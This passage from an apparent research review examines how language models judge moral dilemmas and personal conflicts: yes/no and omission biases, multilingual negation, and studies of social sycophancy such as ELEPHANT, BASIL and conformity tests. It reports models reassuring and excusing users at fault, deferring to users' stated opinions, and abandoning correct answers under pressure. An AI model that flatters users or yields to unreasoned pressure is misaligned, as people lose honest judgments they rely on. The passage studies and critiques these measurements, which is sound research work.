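The human text still scores higher however much the leaning adds, so no threshold makes the model right about both texts. Many of Laubrock's models also leaned strongly toward one answer. In 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, and the reversed order appeared only in their graded preferences.

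This probably happened because the models relied on the wrong signs. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as evidence of AI, but the AI messages in this collection had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on these messages. A probe trained on the newspaper passages tended to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and vice versa, so signs that work for one kind of text can mislead on another.

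Laubrock then tested whether training could set the direction of the model's judgments. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The added judgments raised d' on the separate newspaper passages from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. Probes could still identify the authorship of the chats about as well as before. The model had learned to use the signs that distinguish AI news from human news, and it applied them to chats as well.

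Training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgments, so this experiment doesn't explain why the developers' own post-training made them worse. In the full training data of OLMo 2 and a large sample of Apertus's, Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. That fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments that models practice, but it doesn't show which examples made other judgments worse.

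## Moral dilemmas asked both ways

Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. There is no agreed right answer about whether to leave, so there is no accuracy gap to measure, but a model can still contradict itself. If it would leave the call, it should say "yes" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that says "no" to both has advised you both to stay and to leave. Over many dilemmas, such pairs of questions directly measure a model's leaning toward "yes" or "no", without labels that people might dispute.

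### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four chatbots of the time: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models either answered as a participant would or advised someone on what to do. There were three comparisons:

- A representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule, for example in a case of assisted suicide. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.
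- Another 474 people answered reworded versions of the moral dilemmas.
- A further 491 people answered everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on the internet forum Reddit.

The models had two biases that are easy to confuse. The first, omission bias, is a preference for not acting. People have it too, and tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. The second is a tendency to answer "no".

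The roommate example can separate the two if we add a second situation in which the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are.

| Situation and question | A model that always says "no" | A model that never acts |
|---|---|---|
| On the call: "Do you leave to help?" | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| On the call: "Do you stay on the call?" | Helps | Doesn't help |
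| With the roommate: "Do you go to the call?" | Helps | Helps |
| With the roommate: "Do you stay and help?" | Doesn't help | Helps |

A difference between the two wordings in one situation shows the leaning towards "no", while a difference between the two situations, averaged over both wordings, shows omission bias.

The models had a stronger omission bias than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in either case. Reversing the question changed choices by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no". An earlier version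 of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception.

Omission bias could look like leniency or strictness in other tests, though it is different from a bias toward agreeing or disagreeing. A model with omission bias would tend to excuse someone who failed to help and condemn someone who broke a rule to do good. The gap between its accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable cases would then depend on how many of the unacceptable cases were failures to act.

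In a fourth study, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without chatbot training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, but the comparison covered only one model family. Bhatt and Ivanova, however, found that chatbot-style training reduced bias on average on the yes-no questions about iguanas and trolleys.

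A more recent benchmark, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the second wording, so it can't distinguish the two biases. It has 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. The benchmark counts answering "no" to both as omission bias. Gemma 3 12B did this on 55% of the dilemmas, GPT-4o mini on 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 6%.

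However, "no" means inaction in both questions, so a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result. Qwen3.5-27B said "no" to both on 16.5% of the dilemmas, and Dong and colleagues had already found that this model prefers "no" on questions about humidifiers and other tools. The rates also depend on the choice of dilemmas. The researchers kept those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it took on different moral philosophies. The eight models' rates averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full pool.

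### Taking the "no" apart

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", the answer "no" is at once a particular word, the option printed last, and the negative verdict. Huang (2026) tried to separate these in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. The revised version of the study covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model reasons before it answers. Its main results come from 1.35 million trials. Of its 20 dilemmas, 19 are word for word from Cheung and colleagues, except for the closing questions, which are new. Two dilemmas about a vet triggered many refusals, so the main comparisons use the other 18.

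Each dilemma comes with two questions that differ by one word: "Do you APPROVE ...?" and "Do you OPPOSE ...?" Let p+ be the share of answers that favour the act when the question says "approve", so that "yes" favours it. Let p− be the share that favour the act when the question says "oppose", so that "no" favours it. Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The model's stance on the act, z, ranges from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour). The pull, b, is the effect of changing the verb. It is zero for a model that answers consistently, positive for one that leans towards "yes" and negative for one that leans towards "no".

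Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 90% of the time. Then p+ is 0.3 and p− is 0.9, which gives

z = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.2

b = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6

The model slightly favours the act but leans strongly towards answering "no". Asked only the "approve" question, it would have seemed to oppose the act. The share of "no" answers across both questions is (1 − b) / 2, which is 80% in this example and does not depend on the model's stance.

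To separate the word from its position, Huang also asked each question with the options reversed, as "no or yes". If b₁ is the pull in the usual order and b₂ the pull in the reversed order, then

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

and the two parts add up to b₁. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of −0.91 in the usual order, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. It therefore said "no" to about 95% of the questions. These figures imply a pull of −0.49 in the reversed order, or "no" to about 75% of the questions. Printing "no" first would have helped, but most of the leaning would have remained.

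The part attributed to the word still does not separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for the negative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with a letter, with "A" meaning yes and "B" meaning no in one prompt and the reverse in another. Combining the two verbs, two letter meanings and two printed orders gives eight versions of each question. Each letter means "yes" in half of them and comes first in half of them, so a preference for a letter or position cancels out, leaving any preference for the affirmative verdict.

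GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-no question, with a pull of −0.08. When it answered with letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, so it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time. If these pulls add up, the word "no" and its position must have contributed about −0.50 on the ordinary question, which hid the pull towards affirming.

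Luna tended to affirm whichever verb the question contained, including the one that condemned the act. This is affirmation bias, because leniency would raise p+ and p− together and leave b at zero. Although the model now answers with a letter instead of writing "yes", the prompt must still say which letter stands for "yes", so reading the word may still have some effect.

### From the first version to the second

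The title of Huang's first version says that the bias reflects order and wording and not "shifts in moral judgment". The data available at the time supported this for the larger models:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models given yes-no questions | 5, in 7 configurations | 10, in 23 configurations |
| Trials | About 200,000 | 1,353,104 |
| Pull towards the affirmative verdict, with letters | About zero in all 7 configurations | +0.42 in GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning |
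| Effect of reasoning on the leaning | Generally smaller | Varies by model and by component |

In the first version, only the Claude models had a substantial pull on yes-no questions. It was −0.32 for Sonnet 4.6 and −0.86 for Haiku 4.5, both without extended reasoning. The pull was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. When the answers were the letters A and B, the pull towards either verdict was near zero, so Huang concluded that models have no general tendency to reject. However, the estimate for Haiku was imprecise, and two small open models did not fit this pattern. One of them, Nemotron 3 Nano, had a pull of +0.26 towards the affirmative verdict with letters. The first version reported this and limited its conclusion to the larger models, but its title did not include that limit.

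Luna, a larger commercial model, had the same kind of pull, but this depended on how the question was reversed. In the revised version's supplement, Huang tested Luna again with the whole question rewritten, as Cheung and colleagues had done, so that "yes" to one question favoured the act and "yes" to the other favoured the alternative. The pull towards the affirmative verdict fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the margins of error included zero.

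So Luna has an affirmation bias when the question swaps "approve" for "oppose", but there is little evidence that it affirms whatever it is asked. The strong pulls towards "no" may be just as sensitive to wording. In the first version, Sonnet 4.6's pull shrank from −0.32 to −0.12 on Cheung and colleagues' original questions. Balancing the order of the options brought it to +0.01, though the margin of error is wide enough that a modest preference for "no" is still possible.

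Reasoning was also a less reliable remedy than it first seemed. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's pull from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting weakened the position effect but did not clearly weaken the word effect. A low reasoning setting moved GPT-5.5's word effect 0.09 towards "no". In Luna, high reasoning effort roughly halved the pull towards the affirmative verdict. Some of these comparisons involve very little reasoning, since Sonnet 4.6 typically used only seven tokens (short pieces of text) of a budget of 8,000.

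### Why close calls matter most

A leaning changes few answers when a model strongly favours one side. Huang describes this with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The model's stance, θ ("theta"), comes from separate ratings of the act. The shift m is the size of the leaning, with a negative value favouring "no". The scale s says how sharply the answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other.

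With m = −0.10 and s = 0.15, which are close to the values for Sonnet 4.6 in the first version, a dilemma on which the model is undecided (θ = 0) gives

p+ = σ(−0.67) = 0.34 and p− = σ(0.67) = 0.66, so b = −0.32

On a dilemma where the model clearly favours the act (θ = 0.5), the same leaning gives

p+ = σ(2.67) = 0.94 and p− = σ(4) = 0.98, so b = −0.05

A small average pull can therefore mean that the model has little leaning or that the test has few close calls. The choice of dilemmas affects this average for much the same reason that the choice of violations affects an accuracy gap.

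Near-zero estimates also need care, because they may not rule out a leaning. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a leaning should have been easy to see. The estimate of m for the word was −0.03, but its margin ran from −0.12 to +0.09, which includes the leaning in the example above.

### Ratings and answers in the model's own words

Huang's ratings avoid "yes" and "no" answers. The models rated how acceptable each act and its alternative were. The questions used a 10- or 100-point scale, put the favourable end high or low, and asked whether the option was acceptable, whether it was right or whether one should choose it. These variations give 24 ratings per dilemma, and their average is θ.

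The ratings were much steadier than the yes-no answers. Across the 23 configurations, changing the form of the rating question typically moved θ by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to almost every yes-no question, but its ratings showed wide differences between dilemmas that those answers did not. For example, it rated an act based on Robin Hood at −0.95 and one about medicine at +0.34.

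In the median configuration, only about a tenth of this variation between forms came from random differences between repeated answers. The rest came from changes in the form of the question, so asking the same rating question again would not have revealed it.

The models also answered in their own words, under instructions not to use yes, no or a letter. Two judge models, at least one of which was also among the models tested, read 23,035 of these answers and recorded which course of action each chose. In 97.5% of cases, both judges found that the answer chose a side, and they always agreed on which one. Their few disagreements were about whether an answer chose a side at all. In the median configuration, the choices correlated with the ratings at 0.87 across dilemmas, so the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly.

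Neither method shows that a judgment is correct, but both allow a rough comparison with people, who had answered most of the same dilemmas for Cheung and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from choices and the model figures from ratings. 21 of the 23 configurations rated the act in the Rwanda dilemma less favourably than people's choices would suggest, while all 23 rated the act in the lifeboat dilemma more favourably. A general leniency or strictness would push the ratings on both dilemmas in the same direction.

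A test that needs one of two answers can also name both courses of action and ask the model to choose. In Huang's first version, this reduced the measured bias to less than 0.1 for every model. It may not always work so well, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Balancing the labels and their order is still necessary.

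### The same "yes" in six languages

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (October 2026) extended this work to English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to up to 105 short stories, each about acceptable conduct, a violation or a contested case. For example, one plain question was whether what Finn did was wrong, and its counterpart was whether it was right.

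All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on the plain questions, whereas Braun's findings in English, German and Polish were mixed. The average lean was −0.11, which corresponds to −0.22 on Huang's earlier scale because this study halves the difference between the two wordings. At that average, about 61% of the answers were "no", compared with 50% for a consistent model. The size of the lean depended on the combination of model and language.

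On the same stories, the same models leaned towards affirming rather than towards "no" when they chose between two full statements marked with letters, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". They tended to pick the statement containing the word from the question, so they were more likely to choose "support" when asked whether they supported Elsa and "oppose" when asked whether they opposed her. This effect was positive in all 48 combinations and averaged +0.08. It resembles a milder form of Luna's affirmation bias, though Huang and colleagues see it as an echo of the question's wording.

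Negative questions cause a different problem. If a model answers "yes" to "Do you not agree with what she did?", it may mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, that's right, I don't". German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative. Japanese speakers usually say "yes" to confirm it. Huang and colleagues required models to begin with "yes" or "no" and then finish the sentence, which showed what the first word meant:

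| Question | How often "yes" went with the positive reading |
|---|---|
| English, "Don't you think ...?" | 99% |
| English, "Do you not agree ...?" or "Do you not oppose ...?" | 22% |
| English, negated adjective, as in "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% |
| French, negated adjective | 91% |
| Chinese, negated adjective | 21% |

Models also differ within a language. For the Japanese version of "Do you not oppose?", a "yes" from Claude Sonnet 5 usually meant that it opposed the act, while a "yes" from Claude Haiku 4.5 usually meant that it did not.

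A program that scores only the first word can therefore record the opposite of the model's full answer. A fixed scoring rule conflicted with the full sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. The apparent leaning between "yes" and "no" also changed direction in 19 of the 48 combinations. Another model classified the meaning of each sentence, which could introduce errors, but native readers agreed with its classifications on 95.5% of 400 replies in four of the languages.

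The judgments themselves were much more stable. The full sentences that followed a forced "yes" or "no" to a negative question ranked the stories in nearly the same order as free answers did, with a median correlation of 0.94. When models chose between labelled statements, the same model's judgments in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language.

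Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or offering full statements in both orders and with both wordings. In the yes-no format, "Was it wrong?" is a safer reversal of "Was it right?" than "Was it not right?", because a "yes" to "Was it wrong?" has only one meaning.

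## Personal conflicts told by one side

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers answer "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole") and vote on each other's answers. One poster couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. In the top-voted answer, a reader said YTA because visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered NTA and praised the poster for intending to clean up.

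In these conflicts, the person asking is also the person being judged, so a model may excuse posters to please them. But it may also excuse them because it is lenient with everyone, or because posters tell only their own side.

### How often models excuse people the crowd blamed

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the ELEPHANT benchmark, tested eight models on 4,000 posts from the forum. The top-voted comment had blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the other half. The paper's best-known result is that models excused 42% of the posters whom the crowd had blamed. The average was 44%, with a range of 18% to 65%, when models could answer only "YTA" or "NTA", and 40% when they replied freely.

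Those figures cover only one kind of poster, so the next table adds the posters the crowd had cleared. It gives d' and c, calculated from the published error rates on the forced choice. A negative c again means the model is biased toward "acceptable", here "NTA".

| Model | % right on cleared / blamed posters | Gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 / 48 | +47 | 1.59 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 / 35 | +44 | 0.42 | −0.60 |
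| Mistral Small 24B | 87 / 44 | +43 | 0.98 | −0.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 / 55 | +30 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 / 56 | +30 | 1.23 | −0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 62 / 66 | −4 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 / 63 | −7 | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 / 82 | −29 | 0.99 | +0.42 |

On average, the models wrongly blamed 25% of the posters whom the crowd had cleared, and three of the eight made more mistakes on these posters than on the blamed ones. Gemini excused the fewest blamed posters but condemned 47% of the cleared ones. GPT-4o had the widest gap between the two groups but was also the best at telling them apart. With its threshold at the midpoint, it would have judged about 79% of each group correctly. Llama 3 8B had almost the same gap but would have reached only 58%, because it could barely tell the groups apart.

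The gap also depends on the format of the answer. When models replied freely, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 47 points to 15, while Llama 4 Scout's rose from −4 to +28. The researchers counted a free reply as blame if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, so the models may look stricter in these results than they sounded to the poster.

Asking for candour mostly lowered the models' threshold for blaming the poster. Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking for direct advice, even if it was critical. In the six models that improved on the paper's main measure, the average share of at-fault posters whom the models excused fell from 48% to 26%, but the share of innocent posters whom they blamed rose from about 23% to 46%. Average accuracy stayed at about 64–65%. GPT-4o was a partial exception, as its accuracy rose from 72% to 75%.

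Leaning somewhat towards "NTA" may be sensible, because the forum clears more posters than it blames, while the test includes equal numbers of each. By the formula given earlier for hotel reviews, GPT-4o's threshold would produce the fewest errors if the forum cleared about four in five posters.

The models' verdicts also depended on whom the poster had quarrelled with. They were more likely than average to blame a guilty poster who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse one who mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother. The models exaggerated a similar tendency in the crowd's verdicts. This looks more like assumptions about who is usually at fault than deference to whoever is asking, though a model could also defer more to some users than to others.

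### Reassurance is not a verdict

The current version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models, including GPT-5, and looks more closely at how they reply. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A reply protects face when it reassures the user, hedges its advice or accepts the user's account of the situation without question. GPT-4o scored the replies for these three features, and its scores matched the majority view of three human annotators in at least 83% of a sample.

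On 2,000 posts where the crowd had blamed the poster, the models reassured the poster 50 percentage points more often than the top human commenters did. They also hedged 57 points more often and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the exception, reassured posters about as often as people did and questioned their framing more often. In a related study of 11 models, Cheng (2025) found that the models explicitly affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation.

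These differences don't measure a gap in accuracy, because the same reply can describe someone's anger as understandable and their behavior as wrong. The human comments used for comparison are also blunt, since they come from strangers on a forum for deciding who is to blame.

### The same conflict from each side

A model that excuses a poster might simply apply different standards from the forum's readers. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the readers had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. A model with consistent standards should clear one narrator and blame the other, even if its choice differs from the readers'.

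*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) includes an example from this set. A 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner first. In the mother's version, she went out with her coworkers for a "much-needed night". The model judges that neither of them is in the wrong.

On average, the 11 models in the ELEPHANT test found neither narrator at fault in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models affirm whichever side the user presents.

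However, a lenient judge would also clear both sides. Readers on the forum can rule that nobody was at fault, but a model limited to "YTA" or "NTA" can express that opinion only by answering "NTA" for each side. The researchers kept only conflicts with a clear wrongdoer, but GPT-4o decided which ones qualified.

The error rates on single posts already predict that models will often clear both narrators of a conflict. If a model judged each story separately, its rate of clearing both would be the share of innocent posters it clears times the share of guilty posters it clears. For GPT-4o, that is 0.95 × 0.52 = 49%, and the actual rate was 40%. For the eight models in the table above, the predicted rates average 35% and the actual rates 47%. The comparison is rough because the posts differ and a model's two verdicts on one conflict may not be independent. Still, much of the 48% seems to repeat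 the earlier finding that models excuse many people who are at fault, and it doesn't explain why they do so.

Retelling the posts also introduces errors. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. When only faithful rewrites were used, the measured sycophancy rate fell by 13 percentage points. Wang also reports a lower rate for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (49%) than for DeepSeek V3 (66%).

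The rewriting instructions may have caused another problem, because they had GPT-4o change "Am I the asshole?" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If the mother asks whether her child was wrong to get angry, "NTA" clears the child. A model that also cleared the child in the original is consistent, but its answers would count as sycophancy. This may affect only a few pairs, since most of the published examples still ask about the narrator.

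### When someone else tells the story

A model may find both narrators not at fault because it tends to side with the user, because it rarely blames anyone, or because each narrator has left out the damaging facts. Two more versions of the story can separate these causes. One keeps every detail but replaces "I" with "she", so the model is no longer judging the person asking. The other is a neutral account with the facts from both sides.

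| Cause | Each party tells the story | Same details in the third person | Neutral account with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Clears both | Blames the wrongdoer | Blames the wrongdoer |
| One-sided facts | Clears both | Clears both | Blames the wrongdoer |
| Leniency | Clears both | Clears both | Clears both |

Cheng and colleagues ran the third-person version as a possible remedy for sycophancy. Their results for three models also serve as a test of its cause:

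| Model | Cleared both sides: first person → third person | Reassured both sides: first person → third person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% → 35% | 69% → 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% → 64% | 64% → 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% → 68% | 57% → 4% |

The verdicts hardly changed, which is evidence that double clearance in these models does not come mainly from a tendency to please the narrator. Reassurance fell sharply, but some of that drop was inevitable because a story about absent people leaves nobody to reassure.

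The third-person test has two problems. "YTA" means "*you're* the asshole", which makes little sense when the user asks about someone else. Some models also replied to third-person requests for advice as if the user were the person described, so they may have inferred that the user was that person. A neutral account would avoid both problems if the question named the person to be judged and offered "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong" as answers. It would also show whether the models are lenient or were just given only one side of the story.

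### The app and the API

Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers, while most people use an app or website. In November 2026, Klem and Peters compared both kinds of access to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 posts in which the crowd had blamed the author and 1,000 of ELEPHANT's two-sided pairs.

ChatGPT cleared both narrators 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both less often in the app (43% of pairs) than through the API (82%). Claude's criticism was also softer in the app, where the share of its replies that counted as indirect was 31 points higher. Random variation doesn't explain the differences in verdicts, because three separate runs in the apps gave the same result for 91% of the pairs.

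Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the app and the API, since the same company runs both. Apps often add instructions that the user can't see, and Gupta and Tanwisuth showed that such instructions can shift a model's threshold substantially. The study couldn't identify which feature of the apps was responsible.

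DeepSeek's lower rate in the app doesn't necessarily mean its judgment is more consistent either. The measure counts only pairs in which the model clears both sides, so a harsher model that blamed both the mother and the child would appear free of sycophancy.

### Pressure from experts and majorities

Another way to test for deference is to tell the model what someone else thinks. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, did this with 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, collecting 972,000 responses from nine models. Before each question, they added a note that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one of the two answers, without giving a reason. The note never mentioned the user's own opinion, so the study measures conformity in general more than sycophancy.

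A helpful note favoured the benchmark's answer and a misleading note opposed it. Kim and Flanigan summarise each model's response as a ratio:

A = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading note

A ratio above 1 means that the model accepts good corrections more readily than bad ones. These are the averages for the most strongly worded notes:

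| Questions | Accuracy before any note | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average ratio A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure on facts but lose this ability on moral questions. The accuracy scores suggest a simpler explanation. Before anyone applied pressure, the models' accuracy on moral questions was already close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so their answers were almost unrelated to the benchmark's labels.

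If a model performs at chance, the ratio should be close to 1, however often the model changes its answer. In both cases that go into the ratio, the model is given a note that contradicts its first answer. It can respond differently to the two only if its wrong answers differ in some way from its right ones, for instance because it is less confident in them. If its answers match the labels only by luck, the right and wrong answers are a random split of the same material and should not differ systematically.

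The factual results fit this explanation at both ends of the scale. Llama 3.2 1B got 53% of the factual questions right and had a ratio of 1.05, the 3B version got 58% right and had a ratio of 0.97, and GPT-4o got 85% right and had a ratio of 3.26. High accuracy isn't enough for a high ratio, though, since two Qwen3 models got more than 70% right and still had ratios below 1.

Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. The ratio on moral questions stayed near 1, at 0.94. But the published counts imply that the models answered these questions correctly only 51% of the time, so the filter didn't rule out the ambiguous ones.

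The counts also show that the models weren't guessing independently. At least seven of the nine gave the same answer on 67% of the moral questions, compared with the 18% expected if each had flipped a coin. Whatever led them to the same answers had little to do with the labels. A shared preference for the first option could explain this, because the first option was the benchmark's answer exactly half the time. So could a fault in how the researchers turned the original moral items into two-option questions.

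The study does show that models often switch to an answer that is endorsed without reasons. On moral questions, GPT-4o mini abandoned 68% of its right answers and GPT-4o 13%. Asking for brief reasoning raised the average share of right answers abandoned from 37% to 51%, and telling models to judge independently of outside consensus lowered it to 16%. The share of wrong answers corrected rose and fell by almost the same amounts, as expected if chance determined which answers were right at first. A fair test of moral selectivity would need questions that the models answer well above chance.

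### How far an opinion should move a judgment

Changing one's mind after hearing an opinion can be reasonable, because opinions can carry information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates reasonable changes from sycophantic ones by comparing how much a model changes its judgment with how much change its own estimates justify.

Suppose a model is asked about Michael, who finishes everything on his plate, and gives a 60% chance that this is acceptable. It then learns that the dinner is in Egypt. When asked separately, it says that a dinner like this would be in Egypt in 10% of the cases where finishing the food is acceptable and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

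P(acceptable, given Egypt) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.33

If the model gives 45%, it has moved too little, and its answer is 12 points higher than its own probabilities imply. If the user adds "I believe this is acceptable" and the answer rises to 60%, the error grows to 27 points. The method uses only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require an agreed right answer about Michael.

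That calculation does not treat the user's opinion as evidence. Atwell and colleagues therefore also attribute the same opinion to a third person, as in "Emma believes", and compare its effect with that of "I believe". They measure the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a model that starts at 50%, a shift of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a shift of 1 is about 23.

| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
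|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

Every model gave the user's opinion extra weight, but the amount varied widely. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when Emma held the opinion, so a test without Emma would have overstated its sycophancy about fivefold. For the small Llama models, nearly all of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

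Even the extra shift may be partly reasonable, because a user who describes a situation probably knows more about it than an unnamed outsider. The results also pool moral stories and NormAd's etiquette cases with forecasts of how conversations will end. These tasks concern people other than the user, so they don't show how much weight a model gives to users who defend their own conduct.

Deferring to a user can also make a model harsher. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that models' moral ratings moved towards a user's view most consistently when that view was negative. Strongly positive views had little effect or even lowered the ratings. A general tendency to approve of people would not produce this pattern, although models that already rated the conduct favourably would have had less room to raise their ratings.

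### Where in training sycophancy appears

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good replies to requests. Preference training then rewards replies that people, or models used in their place, prefer. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with.

Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in three collections of preference data. Among pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones reassured the user, a small but real difference.

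Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. One test used ELEPHANT's scores for reassurance, hedging and accepted framing. Another measured how often the models sided with users who had described their political or philosophical views.

| Test and model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
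|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the increase came before preference training. The main exception was OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose most in the final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

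The results differed in the third test, in which users disputed correct answers to maths and medical questions. The base models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers, and after fine-tuning the rate was lower in all three, at 51–61%. Preference training then lowered it further in two models and raised it slightly in OLMo 3. Giving up a correct answer and comforting a user therefore seem to have partly separate origins. The ELEPHANT score in the table also excludes verdicts about who was at fault, so it is better evidence of where the models' soothing tone comes from than of why they excuse the poster in the park.

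To find which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing. Strengthening this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open conversation, but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly the training examples activated the direction. On average, fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model also came from fine-tuning.

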